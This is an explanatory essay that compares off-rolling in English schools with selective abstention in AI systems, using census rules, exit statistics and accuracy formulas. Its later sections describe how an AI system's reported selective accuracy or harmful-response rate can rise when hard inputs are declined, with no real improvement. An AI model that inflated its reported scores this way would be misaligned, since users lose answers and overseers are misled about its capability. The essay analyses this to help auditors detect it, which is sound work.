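# Off-rolling in English schools and selective abstention in AI systems: detecting scores raised by leaving out hard cases

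## Off-rolling, abstention and the comparison between them

Off-rolling is when an English school removes a pupil, or keeps a pupil away, in the school's interests rather than the pupil's. One suspected motive is to improve the school's league table position, since a pupil who leaves before a set date in the final year of GCSE courses generally does not count in its published exam results. Similarly, some artificial intelligence (AI) systems can decline a hard question or hand it to a person, and a developer can then report accuracy on only the remaining questions. In both settings, a score can rise because pupils or questions have been left out, without any improvement in the teaching or the answers. How well the school case predicts the AI case depends on some details of how England counts its pupils.

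### Leaving an English school

Secondary schools in England teach pupils from Year 7, which begins at age 11, to Year 11, when pupils turn 16 and sit their GCSEs, the national exams in individual subjects. Official documents call Years 10 and 11 "key stage 4". Every school keeps a roll, its register of pupils, and a pupil can come off it in several ways. The family may move house, or the parents may decide to teach the child at home. The head teacher may permanently exclude the pupil, which means formally expelling them. The pupil may also transfer to another school by agreement, which is called a managed move. Pupils who are not in a mainstream classroom because of behaviour, health or circumstance may be taught in alternative provision, such as a pupil referral unit. Some of them stay on their old school's roll, and others transfer to the provider's.

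Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, sets out its current definition of off-rolling in *Inspection information for state-funded schools* (2026), which applies to inspections from 7 September 2026. School leaders off-roll a pupil if they take the pupil off the roll without a formal permanent exclusion, or if they deliberately break the rules in carrying one out. They can also off-roll a pupil who stays on the register, by sending the pupil home or setting a part-time timetable without a formal suspension. Pressuring a parent to withdraw a child also counts, as does pressuring a student over 16 to give up a course.

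None of these is off-rolling unless leaders act in the school's interests rather than the pupil's. A managed move is not off-rolling if it is in the pupil's best interests and follows the statutory guidance. The same is true of a transfer to the roll of an alternative provider that meets those conditions, and of a permanent exclusion made for legitimate reasons and by the proper process. Because the register does not record motive, two pupils could leave one school for the same provider on the same day with identical entries, even if only one of the departures was off-rolling.

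Ofsted's definition of off-rolling does not mention exam results. Putting a pupil on a part-time timetable may give the school a quieter classroom or reduce the demand on staff, but the pupil stays on the roll and still counts in the school's results. By contrast, a lawful exclusion in November of Year 11 can change the published score but is not off-rolling. Evidence that a pupil's departure raised a score is therefore not enough to show that the school off-rolled anyone.

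### The count date

State schools report their rolls to the government in a census three times a year, in October, January and May. FFT Education Datalab, a research group that works with school records, wrote in 2018 that for league tables "everything hinges" on the January census of Year 11. In 2026 that census fell on 15 January, according to the Department for Education's *2026 KS4 June checking exercise* (2026), the guidance schools use to correct their pupil lists before the results come out. A school's results include pupils on its Year 11 roll that day, but generally not a pupil who left in December.

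The rule is all or nothing. A pupil who leaves a school at Christmas in Year 11 has spent 13 of the 15 terms from Year 7 to Year 11 there, but none of that pupil's GCSE results count towards the school's score. FFT Education Datalab has calculated an alternative that divides each pupil's results among schools in proportion to the terms spent at each, which would leave this school with 87 per cent of the responsibility.

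Schools can ask the Department for Education to take certain pupils off the list even though they were on the roll in January. It accepts requests for:

- pupils who have died, or who have a terminal illness or a critical one that kept them from school or exams;
- pupils who left England permanently, and came off the roll, before the exam period began on 7 May 2026;
- recent arrivals whose first language is not English, who come from a country where English is not an official language, and who first joined an English school on or after 1 September 2023;
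- pupils in some cases of police or social care involvement, and some who have gone missing from education altogether;
- pupils who moved to another school with published results, provided that school claims them.

Each kind of removal request has its own conditions, and most need documents. The department rejects requests based on special educational needs or non-attendance. Home education and permanent exclusion are grounds for removal only if they came before the January census, so a Year 11 pupil who leaves for either reason in February still counts in the school's results. The league table therefore gives schools no incentive to remove a pupil that late, though they may have other reasons to do so.

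A school that admits a pupil whom another state school permanently excluded after 1 September 2024 can ask to leave that pupil out of its results. According to FFT Education Datalab, the older version of this rule was meant to avoid penalising schools for taking in such pupils. That aim is sensible, but the rule means that a pupil excluded in the autumn of Year 11 can end up in no school's published results.

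The department does not publish results for alternative providers. The results of a pupil who attends one count towards the mainstream or special school where they were on the roll in January, so a school gains nothing in the tables by sending a pupil elsewhere for lessons while keeping them registered. But if the school takes the pupil off its roll before the census, and the pupil is registered only with the alternative provider, their results count towards no mainstream or special school.

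One rule does count pupils who have left a school. A school may ask the department to record a pupil aged 15 or over as being in Year 10 rather than Year 11, which takes the pupil out of that summer's results. The department then adds the pupil back to the same school's results a year later, even if the pupil has since left.

### Where Progress 8 stands

The score most often at issue is Progress 8, which compares a pupil's points across eight GCSE-level qualifications with the average for pupils who had similar results in national tests at age 11. The pupil's score is the difference divided by ten, because English and maths normally count twice, and the school's score is the average of its pupils' scores.

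Schools currently have no new Progress 8 score to raise. The age-11 tests were cancelled in 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic, so the Department for Education could not calculate the measure for 2024/25 and will not be able to for 2025/26 (*Secondary accountability measures*, 2025). It expects to resume with the 2026/27 results. Meanwhile, scores from 2022/23 and 2023/24 have stayed on display alongside attainment measures.

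The gap leaves the motive to lose pupils in place and may strengthen it. Attainment scores are not adjusted for where a pupil started. In 2023/24, pupils with low results at age 11 averaged 27.3 points on Attainment 8, the raw score behind Progress 8, against 46.3 for those in the middle band, according to the technical guide to the Department for Education's *Key stage 4 performance measures and targeted RISE extension* (2026). Both groups averaged zero on Progress 8, because it compares pupils with others who had similar results at age 11. A pupil who arrives far behind and then does well earns the school credit under Progress 8 but may still lower its average attainment.

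The measure may also return in a different form. Ministers announced in 2025 that they would revise it, and according to Schools Week's *DfE ignores Francis review and proposes sweeping Progress 8 reform*, the new version would first apply to GCSEs sat in 2029. The Department for Education consulted on its plans from 23 February to 4 May 2026, proposing to reserve two of the eight places for science and two for subjects from two different groups out of humanities, creative subjects and languages. A decision was due in the summer, but by October the date had changed to "due course", as Booth (2026) reported in *Delay to Progress 8 reforms could hinder GCSE choices*.

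Updated plans for the league tables finally came out on 30 November, according to Schools Week's *Curriculum and assessment reforms* (2026). The same day, the Department for Education opened *Education for all* (2026), a consultation on the whole national curriculum that again invites views on Progress 8 and runs until 7 February 2027. *DfE to ‘carefully monitor’ progress 8 reforms, minister says* (Kenney, 2026) reports that the schools minister, Georgia Gould, has since promised to monitor the reforms carefully amid worries about a fall in humanities.

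The incentive to off-roll comes from which pupils count, but most of this argument is about subjects. One of the February proposals does bear on that incentive. It would add a progress measure for pupils with low results at age 11, many of whom take fewer than eight subjects that count.

### Abstention in AI systems

An AI system abstains when it gives no substantive answer to an input, whether the model declines or a rule outside the model blocks the answer. The abstention is a deferral if the case goes to a person or another system, and a refusal if nobody else takes it up.

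For example, a postal machine is given 100 envelopes with handwritten postcodes. It reads 80 of them and gets 72 right. It passes another 15 to a clerk (deferral) and returns the remaining 5 to their senders as illegible (refusal). Its coverage, the share of all inputs that it answers, is 80 per cent. Its selective accuracy, the share of answered inputs that it gets right, is 72 out of 80, or 90 per cent. If an engineer then made it guess at the other 20 envelopes and 6 guesses were right, it would have read 78 of the 100 correctly, so its all-input accuracy is 78 per cent.

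Next, the operator raises the confidence the machine must reach before it gives a reading. It now reads 60 of the same 100 envelopes and gets 57 right, so selective accuracy rises from 90 to 95 per cent. All-input accuracy is still 78 per cent, because the machine is no better at reading handwriting than before. Whether the post as a whole has improved depends largely on the clerks, who have more envelopes to deal with and whose work isn't counted in either figure.

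Safety scores can change in a similar way. A harmful-response rate is the number of harmful answers divided by the number of requests in a stated set, so a useless system that refuses every request has a rate of zero.

### The comparison as a claim

The comparison becomes testable once it has conditions attached. It predicts that hard cases will leave, and that a published score will rise as they do without any improvement in the underlying work, where:

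1. the score leaves out exits, meaning cases that enter the system and leave before anyone scores them;
2. the party that receives the score controls those exits;
3. that party can predict which cases will score badly;
4. removing a case is cheaper than improving on it;
5. nobody sees what happens to the cases after removal.

Recalculating a score with the missing cases included tests whether leaving them out raised it. If a school's results or a model's accuracy still rise by just as much, the improvement is real and the comparison between off-rolling and abstention does not hold for that score. If most of the gain disappears, leaving out those cases produced it. That result would still not show the motive for leaving them out, for the same reason that the school register does not.

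England's count date meets the first condition for pupils who leave before January. In AI, whether the condition is met depends on the measure. Selective accuracy excludes abstentions by definition, while a test that marks every unanswered question wrong does not reward a system for abstaining.

Schools only partly control which pupils leave. A head teacher decides on exclusions but not on whether a family moves away for work. Home education falls between the two because parents make the choice but a school may pressure them, which is presumably why Ofsted's definition of off-rolling includes pressure. AI developers have more control over which cases their systems decline. They can set a confidence threshold or train a model to decline whole topics, although a customer or a law may require some refusals.

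To raise its Progress 8 score by removing pupils, a school has to predict who will finish with few qualifications, because those pupils lower the score most. Low results at age 11 are not enough to go on, because the measure already adjusts for them. In the Department for Education's 2023/24 figures, pupils with low results at age 11 averaged +0.57 if they scored in all eight of the measure's places and −1.16 if they scored in seven or fewer. Pupils with no scoring result at all averaged −2.40 if they had started in the low band and −4.06 if they had started in the middle band, where the benchmark is higher. In a year group of 180 whose other members average zero, one pupil at −4.06 lowers a simple average by about 0.02, and ten such pupils lower it by about 0.23. These figures come from finished exams, but by the autumn of Year 11 a school has a fair idea of who has stopped attending and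 who is taking only four subjects.

For an AI system, the equivalent knowledge is a confidence estimate that tracks its errors. Without one, the system abstains almost at random, which lowers coverage but leaves selective accuracy about the same. This makes scores harder to judge, because the better the estimate tracks errors, the more abstention alone can raise selective accuracy.

In both schools and AI systems, leaving out hard cases seems to take less work than doing better on them, though the difference is greater in software. Getting a persistently absent 15-year-old through eight exams takes months of staff time with no guarantee of success, while persuading a tired parent to withdraw the child takes an afternoon. (A permanent exclusion done properly takes longer.) Changing a model's abstention threshold takes minutes, while making the model better at the questions it gets wrong may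 take new data and another round of training.

Of the conditions, England meets the fifth least well. The termly census lets researchers trace many pupils from one school to the next, and the department expects a school that removes a pupil for home education to have told the local authority. A parent who looks up a school's results sees none of this information. An AI operator has no national census to report to, and unless it records the questions its system did not answer, there may be no way to trace them.

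Off-rolling harms the pupil, who loses a school place or part of an education for the school's benefit, whereas an AI system that withholds a wrong answer may well protect the person who asked. It is better for a letter to wait a day for a clerk than to go to the wrong town, and it is even more important to avoid giving a wrong dose of medicine. A low coverage figure is therefore not in itself evidence of misconduct, and the blame attached to off-rolling should not extend to every system that declines to answer.

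How much protection the user gets depends on how many of the withheld answers would have been wrong. When the operator of the postal machine raised the threshold, the machine rejected 20 envelopes that it had previously read. It had misread 5 of them and read the other 15 correctly. Those 15 letters now wait for a clerk or go back to their senders.

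## Judging what the English exit data prove

English schools do not have to record why a pupil has left, so nobody can count off-rolling directly. The Education Policy Institute, an independent research body, instead listed every departure from a secondary school, removed those that a formal exclusion or a family reason seemed to explain, and called the rest "unexplained exits". The total for one year group, 55,309, made national news in April 2019. How well this figure measures off-rolling depends on which departures the institute removed.

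### How the institute sorts exits

In their working paper *Unexplained pupil exits from schools* (2019), Crenna-Jennings and Hutchinson followed 603,705 pupils whose dates of birth put them in the year group that took GCSEs in 2017, and did the same for the year groups of 2014 and 2011. They used an anonymous reference number to link each pupil's entries in the termly school censuses, and added records of exclusion, absence, social care and results at age 11. Five years of secondary school contain 15 censuses, with 14 intervals between them. They counted an exit whenever a pupil was on one school's roll at one census and on a different roll, or none, at the next.

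A census records where pupils are enrolled on a single day, so this method misses the exit of a pupil who leaves in November and returns before mid-January. Alternative provision is harder to follow because its separate census takes place only in January, so a pupil who moves there in March can appear to have vanished.

The researchers then removed moves that the school system produces. When a school becomes an academy (a state school outside local authority control), it gets a new reference number, so they linked the old and new numbers to avoid counting every pupil as a leaver. They also discarded autumn arrivals at any school that at least 20 pupils joined together, and summer departures from any school that at least 80 per cent of pupils left, because middle schools pass on whole year groups. The rule on arrivals can hide off-rolling. FFT Education Datalab's *Who's left 2019, part two*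 (2019) points out that off-rolling can involve a move to a university technical college or a studio school, vocational schools that recruit partway through secondary education. If 20 pupils join one of these schools together in September, the rule discards them all, including any whose old school pressed them to go.

Permanent exclusions had their own category, with about 4,900 in the 2017 year group. This separates a lawful, recorded procedure from other exits, but the category also includes any exclusion that a head carried out improperly, which Ofsted now treats as off-rolling.

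The rules for family-driven exits do most of the sorting, and the institute changed several of them for its final report in October 2019.

| Exits that counted as family-driven in April 2019 | How the rule can go wrong | Change in October 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| The pupil changes school and home address in the same term | Misses families who wait a term before changing school; excuses the school if a pupil it pushed out also moves house | A school change in the following term counts too |
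| The pupil moves to a school with a higher Ofsted grade | Excuses a school that steers a pupil towards a better one; can never apply to a school already graded Outstanding | No longer family-driven |
| The pupil moves to a special school | Parents may agree only because the mainstream school gave too little support | None |
| The pupil leaves the state system, having joined it after Reception, the first school year | Assumes emigration or private schooling for pupils who may have been settled for years; misses emigrants who started school in England on time | Scaled to local emigration estimates |
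| The pupil is Gypsy, Roma or Traveller | Hides departures in a group at high risk of exclusion | Applies only to pupils who leave more than once, or in a group of at least five |
| The pupil leaves the state system while living near Wales or Scotland | Assumes a school over the border when the child may be at home | None |

Smaller rules cover children of military families, adoption and changes in a child's legal status in care. "Home address" here means a small statistical area of about 1,500 people, because the researchers did not have exact addresses.

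None of these records show many of the good reasons for changing school. A bullied child may move to another school across town, and a child on a waiting list may get a place at the school the parents originally wanted. Both moves can be counted as unexplained exits, as can a move to a private school or a move to alternative provision without an exclusion. Hazell reports in *One in 12 secondary pupils?*, an analysis for the education magazine Tes, that Leora Cruddas of the Confederation of School Trusts objected to including moves to alternative provision, because a move to good provision is "often in a young person's interests". Hazell also notes that a teaching union, the National Education Union, paid for the research and that some people would not consider it impartial. But the researchers published their rules in full and asked for criticism before they named any group of schools.

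### The totals and how far they depend on the rules

Under the April rules, the 2017 year group had 55,309 unexplained exits. They involved 49,101 pupils, or 8.1 per cent of the year group, and 5,389 of those pupils had more than one. The termly figures add up to about 108,000 exits of all kinds, so slightly more than half were unexplained.

Some pupils were much more likely to leave in this way than others. At least one unexplained exit occurred for:

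- 40.9 per cent of pupils with persistent authorised absence;
- 34.6 per cent of those who entered care while at secondary school;
- 32.1 per cent of those with a permanent exclusion at some point;
- 24.3 per cent of those with social, emotional or mental health needs;
- 13.5 per cent of those who had ever been eligible for free school meals;
- 12.1 per cent of those in the lowest quarter for results at age 11, against 5.1 per cent in the highest quarter.

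The absence figure is the most striking and the hardest to interpret. The researchers measured absence over all five years, so some of it may have come after the exit, and they acknowledged that schools may have directed some absences themselves.

The exits were also concentrated, with 6 per cent of schools (about 330) accounting for 23 per cent of the national figure. Each of these schools had at least 30 unexplained exits from the year group over the five years. Crenna-Jennings and Hutchinson chose 30 because it is roughly the size of a class, but large schools reach a fixed number more easily than small ones. At the national average of about nine unexplained exits per hundred pupils, a school with eleven classes in the year would reach 30. In a year group of 180, 30 exits would be nearly twice the average rate. That would be a reason to ask the school questions, though Ofsted, which has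 its own method of screening schools for high numbers of leavers, says in *Off-rolling* (2019) that there are often reasonable explanations.

In October 2019 Crenna-Jennings and Hutchinson raised the figure for the same year group to 69,299 exits by 61,123 pupils, or 10.1 per cent. One of their two main reasons was that they now counted moves to schools with a better Ofsted grade as unexplained. During the consultation people had told them that the old rule was unfair to Outstanding schools, and that parents of children with special needs care more about support and the head teacher than about a grade. About 12,100 of the exits in the new total were moves of this kind.

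The other reason was emigration. In April the researchers had assumed a family reason whenever a pupil who joined after Reception left the state system. In October they compared the number of these exits in each local authority with official estimates of how many people had left England from that area. If the estimates implied a quarter as many departures as the April rule, each exit had a one-in-four chance of still being counted as family-driven, and the researchers counted the rest as unexplained.

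Nearly 14,000 exits changed category only because the rules differed, so it would be unwise to rely much on either total. The trend is more reliable, because unexplained exits rose by 12 or 13 per cent between the 2014 and 2017 year groups under both sets of rules.

Both totals include managed moves. To estimate how many there were, the researchers counted pupils who were on two rolls at once, as usually happens during a trial at a new school, and found 3,296 cases in the 2017 year group. A six-week trial overlaps with a census only if it falls within about 13 of the 35 weeks in the school year, so they scaled the number up to 8,874, or 12.8 per cent of unexplained exits. They did not subtract these moves, partly because parents had told them that some schools threatened permanent exclusion unless the parents agreed in writing to a move.

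The institute's 2024 update, *Unexplained school transfers and managed moves*, by Crenna-Jennings, Gedikoglu and colleagues, has a lower headline number because it counts only moves from one school to another and leaves out pupils who disappear from the records. On that definition, 34,257 pupils in the 2019 year group, about 6 per cent, made 37,573 unexplained transfers. Comparing that total with the earlier 69,299 would wrongly suggest that the problem had nearly halved. When the researchers recalculated the 2017 figures in the same way, they got 34,350 transfers by 31,298 pupils, so the number of pupils affected had risen by about 9 per cent.

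For the update, the researchers also asked local authorities for their records of managed moves. Only 66 could supply any, and their records showed just over 5,300 moves in 2018/19. Among the 38 authorities with data on outcomes, about three in five managed moves ended with the pupil back at the original school. In two areas, the researchers found explicit evidence that a pupil could face exclusion if the parents refused the move, which government guidance forbids.

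### Exits before and after the count date

If league tables influence when pupils leave, exits should rise in the autumn of Year 11 and fall after the January census. The April figures for the 2017 year group show this pattern.

| Interval between censuses | Unexplained exits | Family-driven exits | Permanent exclusions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Year 10, October to January | 3,703 | 2,749 | 634 |
| Year 10, January to May | 3,351 | 2,472 | 618 |
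| Year 10, May, to Year 11, October | 4,118 | 3,355 | 462 |
| Year 11, October to January | 5,104 | 1,776 | 641 |
| Year 11, January to May | 1,328 | 935 | 229 |

Unexplained exits between October and January were 38 per cent higher in Year 11 than in Year 10, while family-driven exits were 35 per cent lower. In Year 11, unexplained exits fell by 74 per cent after the January count date, even though the period from January to May is longer than the one from October to January. In Year 10, they fell by only 10 per cent.

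Some of the fall in unexplained exits after January has an innocent cause. Few people want to change a child's school weeks before GCSEs, and family-driven exits also almost halved after January. But the approaching exams should have discouraged moves in the autumn too, as they apparently did among families, yet unexplained exits rose then.

A less obvious explanation is the way the rules sort exits. The address rule applies only to pupils who move to another school. A family that moves house in November of Year 11 may find no school willing to take a child halfway through exam courses, and may teach the child at home until June. That exit counts as unexplained because the records show no new school. The October report shows that destinations did change in this way. Unexplained exits to other schools fell from 2,123 in the autumn of Year 10 to 1,759 in the autumn of Year 11, while those to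 unknown destinations rose from 2,329 to 4,226.

Under the October rules, unexplained exits rose by 1,533 between the two autumns, while family-driven exits fell by 1,105. If the whole of that fall came from families who moved as usual but were counted as unexplained because their children had no new school, that would still leave 428 extra exits. Some of the fall was probably real, so the true number of extra exits is likely to be between 428 and 1,533.

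In the autumn of Year 11, schools may also remove the names of pupils who have already gone. If a pupil has not been seen since July, a school has good reason to find out before the census whether the family has moved abroad, because a pupil who stays on the roll with no exam results will lower the school's average. The count date would then determine when the name is removed, but no child would lose a place. The October rules allow for such "ghost pupils" only when a school joins an academy trust. Emigration alone explains less. FFT Education Datalab (2018) could not rule it out as a cause of year-to-year changes, but there is no obvious reason for families to emigrate more in the autumn of Year 11 than a year earlier.

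The 2014 year group seems to break the pattern, perhaps partly because of missing data. Its highest figure for October to January was in Year 9, with 4,469 unexplained exits, against 2,665 in Year 10 and 3,730 in Year 11. These pupils were in Year 9 in autumn 2011, and home-address records are missing from that year's summer and autumn censuses, so the researchers had to apply the address rule across a longer gap. Under the October rules, Year 11 has slightly more exits than Year 9, with 4,441 against 4,358. Exits to unknown destinations, which do not depend on the address rule in the same way, rose from 2,184 in Year 10 to 3,298 in Year 11.

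The pattern is also older than Progress 8, which became the main league table measure in 2016. In the 2011 year group, unexplained exits rose from 3,082 in the autumn of Year 10 to 4,921 in the autumn of Year 11, then fell to 968. Address records are missing for this group too, but the researchers estimated that this affected only 134 of the Year 11 exits. The main measure at the time, the share of pupils with five good GCSEs, depended on the same January roll.

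A longer series from the Department for Education shows no consistent rise in moves between Year 10 and Year 11. Its *Ad-hoc notice* (2022) counts all moves except permanent exclusions and routine transfers, including those made for family reasons. For the four cohorts that finished Year 11 between 2015 and 2018, moves between October and January were 5 to 16 per cent higher in Year 11 than in Year 10. They were 5 per cent lower for the 2019 cohort and 24 per cent lower for the 2020 cohort (4,916 against 6,479), before the pandemic had closed any schools.

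Neither the exam calendar nor the count date changed in those years, so neither can by itself explain why the autumn rise disappeared. Ofsted, however, was paying more attention to off-rolling. It had published its first analysis of pupil movements in June 2018, and warned that under its new inspection regime, from September 2019, schools caught off-rolling would probably be graded inadequate for leadership. Schools may have stopped off-rolling pupils. They may also have become more cautious about legitimate moves, and the department warns in its notice that its data cannot identify off-rolling.

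### What teachers and the government said

Teachers are closer to these decisions than anyone analysing census data. In 2019 the polling company YouGov surveyed more than 1,000 primary and secondary teachers for Ofsted, and the researchers also interviewed teachers and senior leaders with direct experience of off-rolling. Ofsted's *Teachers say parents need help to resist off-rolling pressure* reports that a quarter of teachers had seen off-rolling in their schools, and two-thirds of those thought it was increasing. Half of the respondents said the main reason was to manipulate league tables. Teachers said it happened mostly in Years 10 and 11, before schools' results are settled, or in Year 9, before exam courses begin.

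A quarter of teachers reporting off-rolling does not mean that a quarter of schools do it, because several teachers at one school may have had the same pupil in mind, and someone with a long career may have been recalling an event from years before. Ofsted also reported a mixed understanding of off-rolling, and many respondents thought it overlapped with legitimate practices. Some may therefore have counted a proper managed move, while others may have seen a parent talked into home education and not counted it. The answers about league tables are opinions about what head teachers were thinking, but they are informed opinions, and the interviews included people who had taken part in the decisions. Some interviewees described "fear-mongering", in which managers gave parents a worst-case account of the child's future at the school.

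The Department for Education's *EPI report on removed pupils* (2019), replying to the April figures on the day they came out, said that there are legitimate reasons for moving children around the system and that removing a pupil because of academic results is illegal. The first point is right, and the institute's researchers agreed with it. The second does not show that such removals are rare, since a school that breaks the law has good reason to give another explanation. A response to the October figures, in FE News' *Thousands of pupils in England routinely removed from schools*, also said that not all unexplained exits are off-rolling, but added that Ofsted had already marked schools down after finding cases of it. So off-rolling does happen, and the dispute is about how common it is.

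### Studies that can test for a motive

To infer motive, researchers need cases where the reward for removing someone changes while the person stays much the same. Some of the best examples come from the United States.

David Figlio, in *Testing, Crime and Punishment* (2006), studied school suspensions in Florida over the four years around the introduction of high-stakes tests. He looked at 41,803 incidents in which two pupils were suspended together, and compared the length of each pupil's suspension with their test results from the year before. The weaker pupil tended to get the longer suspension at any time of year, which might reflect prejudice or a worse disciplinary record. But the gap grew substantially around the time of the tests, and only in the grades that took them. A worse disciplinary record would not explain that pattern. The most likely explanation is that some schools were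 keeping weak pupils at home while other pupils sat the test.

In the 1990s, Texas schools could exempt some pupils from the state test, for instance because of special educational needs. The state rated schools on the pass rates of particular groups of pupils as well as the overall pass rate, so exempting one pupil could do a lot to help a school's rating if the pupil's group was near the threshold, but nothing if the group was well above it. In *Tinkering toward Accolades* (2006), Julie Cullen and Randall Reback tested whether schools exempted more pupils when doing so was more likely to help their rating. They compared changes in exemption rates between groups within a school, between schools, and between periods with different rating rules, and found a moderate amount of strategic behaviour. A moderate effect is believable, since most exemptions presumably went to children who needed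 them.

Hospitals have faced a similar incentive. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began to publish death rates for heart bypass surgery, and a surgeon could improve the figure by declining to operate on very ill patients. David Dranove and colleagues, in *Is More Information Better?* (2003), used national records of older patients to compare those two states with the rest of the country, before and after publication. They followed heart attack patients, including those who never had surgery, so a patient whom a surgeon turned away still counted. Surgery shifted towards healthier patients. Sicker patients were better matched to hospitals, but overall the sickest had worse outcomes and treatment cost more. This happened even though the published rates allowed for how ill patients were, much as Progress 8 allows for results at age 11. Presumably doctors could see risks that the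 adjustment missed.

*Autonomous Schools and Strategic Pupil Exclusion* (Machin and Sandi, 2018) is a causal study of English schools, though it deals with formal exclusion. It examined whether academies had improved their results by expelling weak pupils in Year 11. The study compared schools that had become academies with schools that would do so later, and included only pupils who had enrolled before the change, so that a different intake could not explain the result. Sandi reports in *Do UK academies use exclusions to play the system?* that becoming an academy raised the chance of permanent exclusion before the January census by 0.083 percentage points. For academies that opened before 2010, mostly struggling schools in poor areas, the increase was 0.282 points, or one extra pupil every two years in a year group of 180.

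Machin and Sandi concluded that the schools excluded pupils because of strict discipline, not to manipulate their results. When they put the excluded pupils back into the results, the improvement in the early academies remained. Each of those pupils would have had to lower the scores of everyone else in the year by more than 30 per cent of a standard deviation to cancel it, which is implausibly large. The academies with the biggest rises in exclusion were not the ones with the biggest gains in results. They had also excluded more pupils who still took their GCSEs at the school, which does not raise a school's average.

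This is good evidence that exclusions did not produce the improvement. It is weaker evidence about why schools excluded pupils, because a head could expel a pupil to improve the results and gain almost nothing. Machin and Sandi also found that the pupils whom academies excluded were no weaker than those whom the comparison schools excluded, but we would expect that if both kinds of school were removing weak pupils before January. Permanent exclusion also involves a review by the governors and, if parents object, an independent panel. A school that wanted to lose a pupil quietly would be more likely to speak to the parents informally, and the study does not cover departures arranged that way.

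It reports that almost 80 per cent of Year 11 exclusions between 2001/02 and 2014/15 came before the January census, compared with well below half in each younger year group. The share could be high because exclusions rose in the autumn, which would suggest off-rolling, or because they fell in the spring. In the institute's data for the 2017 year group, they fell in the spring. Schools permanently excluded 634 pupils in the autumn of Year 10 and 641 in the autumn of Year 11, but only 229 between that January and May. Heads may see little point in expelling pupils who will be gone by the summer. Unexplained exits, however, did rise in the autumn.

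### Selection, timing and motive

Pupils with an unexplained exit are poorer than their classmates on average and have lower results, but this does not show that schools picked them out, because pupils who move for any reason have much the same profile. In the Department for Education's figures for the 2019 year group, 33 per cent of all pupils had been eligible for free school meals at some point in the six years before a secondary school census, compared with 52 per cent of pupils who moved and 53 per cent of those who moved to an unknown destination. For special educational needs, the three figures were 26, 42 and 43 per cent. Poor families move house more often, and struggling children change school more often, so these proportions would look much the same if no school had ever off-rolled anyone.

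The timing of the exits is better evidence that the count date matters, at least up to 2018, but it concerns rather few pupils. England has around 3,000 state secondary schools, so the 428 to 1,533 extra exits in the autumn of Year 11 come to between one for every seven schools and one for every two. Off-rolling could be much more common than that, because pupils who leave in Year 9 or 10 are also missing from the results but would not show up as a rise before the census. It could also be less common, if many of the extra exits came from schools clearing their registers.

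Given the Florida study, it is reasonable to expect that some English schools would remove pupils to raise their scores, and Ofsted has found schools that off-rolled. Neither shows what share of the 55,309 exits, or of the 69,299, happened for that reason. In their 2024 update, Crenna-Jennings and colleagues asked the government to start recording the reason for every move.

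## Calculating how abstention changes a reported rate

Researchers can only estimate what a pupil who disappears from English school records would have scored. AI developers can usually run the model again, make it answer the inputs on which it abstained, and calculate how much of the reported rate comes from abstention.

### Coverage and selective accuracy

The rates in the postal example have standard formulas, which Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) applies to modern AI. If a system receives N inputs, answers n of them and gets k right, then:

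- coverage = n ÷ N
- selective accuracy = k ÷ n
- selective risk = (n − k) ÷ n, or 1 minus selective accuracy

Because N does not appear in selective accuracy, a developer who publishes only that figure has not told readers how many inputs went unanswered.

A hypothetical system receives 1,000 inputs, 800 easy and 200 hard. It gets 760 of the easy ones right (95 per cent) and 80 of the hard ones (40 per cent), for an overall accuracy of 84 per cent. The developer then adds a rule that makes it abstain on 150 of the hard inputs, chosen at random. It answers the other 50 and, at its usual rate, gets 20 right. It now has 780 correct answers out of 850, a selective accuracy of 91.8 per cent at 85 per cent coverage.

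All-input accuracy is still 84 per cent, since the system would get 60 of the 150 declined inputs right if it had to answer them. But users now receive 60 fewer correct answers, and the number of wrong ones falls from 160 to 70.

The rate rose because the rule selected hard inputs for abstention. If the system had abstained on 150 of the 1,000 inputs at random, it would have withheld about 126 correct answers and 24 wrong ones, leaving 714 correct out of 850, which is still 84 per cent. The remaining inputs would be a random sample of the whole, so their expected accuracy would be the same, though any one draw would typically differ by about half a percentage point. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports experiments in which the accuracy of a system that abstained at random stayed flat on every dataset as coverage fell.

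Both results follow from one formula. If c is coverage, a is all-input accuracy, and w is the accuracy the system would have had on the inputs it declined, then:

selective accuracy = a + ((1 − c) ÷ c) × (a − w)

In the example, the second term is (0.15 ÷ 0.85) × (0.84 − 0.40), or 7.8 percentage points. The term is zero when the declined inputs are as hard as the average input, and negative when they are easier. Selective accuracy would have been 98.8 per cent if all 150 withheld answers had been wrong, and 81.2 per cent if all had been right. Coverage would be 85 per cent and all-input accuracy 84 per cent in either case, so an auditor needs to know w as well as how often the system abstained.

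A model can abstain at about the right rate and still abstain on the wrong problems. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues trained a small model to decide which maths problems to attempt and which to pass to a stronger system. One version chose to attempt 82.4 per cent of all the problems, close to the 81.8 per cent it could solve, but only 79.0 per cent of its decisions to attempt or pass were right.

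Some developers instead publish a single score over all inputs. Such a score has to give an abstention some value, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, even though it seems to avoid the problem of the missing denominator. If the score is the share of all inputs answered correctly, an abstention counts the same as a wrong answer, and the invented system drops from 84 to 78 per cent when it starts to abstain. If the score is the hallucination rate, meaning wrong answers as a share of all inputs, an abstention counts the same as a correct answer, and the system improves from 16 to 7 per cent. Subtracting the second score from the first puts an abstention halfway between a correct and a wrong answer, and the result rises from 68 to 71. The choice of score can also change how models rank. When *The Missing "I Don't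 Know"* (2026) re-scored some older models on a test of short factual questions, subtracting wrong answers from right ones moved GPT-4o from second place to sixth.

### The risk-coverage curve

Many systems, like the postal machine, abstain when an answer's confidence score is below a threshold. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold.

The table gives some points on the curve for the invented system, assuming the confidence score separates hard inputs from easy ones but carries no other information.

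| Coverage | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Selective accuracy | Selective risk |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 840 | 160 | 84.0% | 16.0% |
| 95% | 820 | 130 | 86.3% | 13.7% |
| 90% | 800 | 100 | 88.9% | 11.1% |
| 85% | 780 | 70 | 91.8% | 8.2% |
| 80% | 760 | 40 | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 475 | 25 | 95.0% | 5.0% |

From right to left, the curve falls until coverage reaches 80 per cent, where the system no longer answers any hard inputs. It then stays flat because the system can't distinguish between the remaining easy inputs and abstains on them at random. With a better confidence score, the curve would keep falling.

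A user with a hard question never gets an answer from this system, even though it has 95 per cent accuracy at 80 per cent coverage. The curve does not show this because it records how many inputs the system declined, but not which kind.

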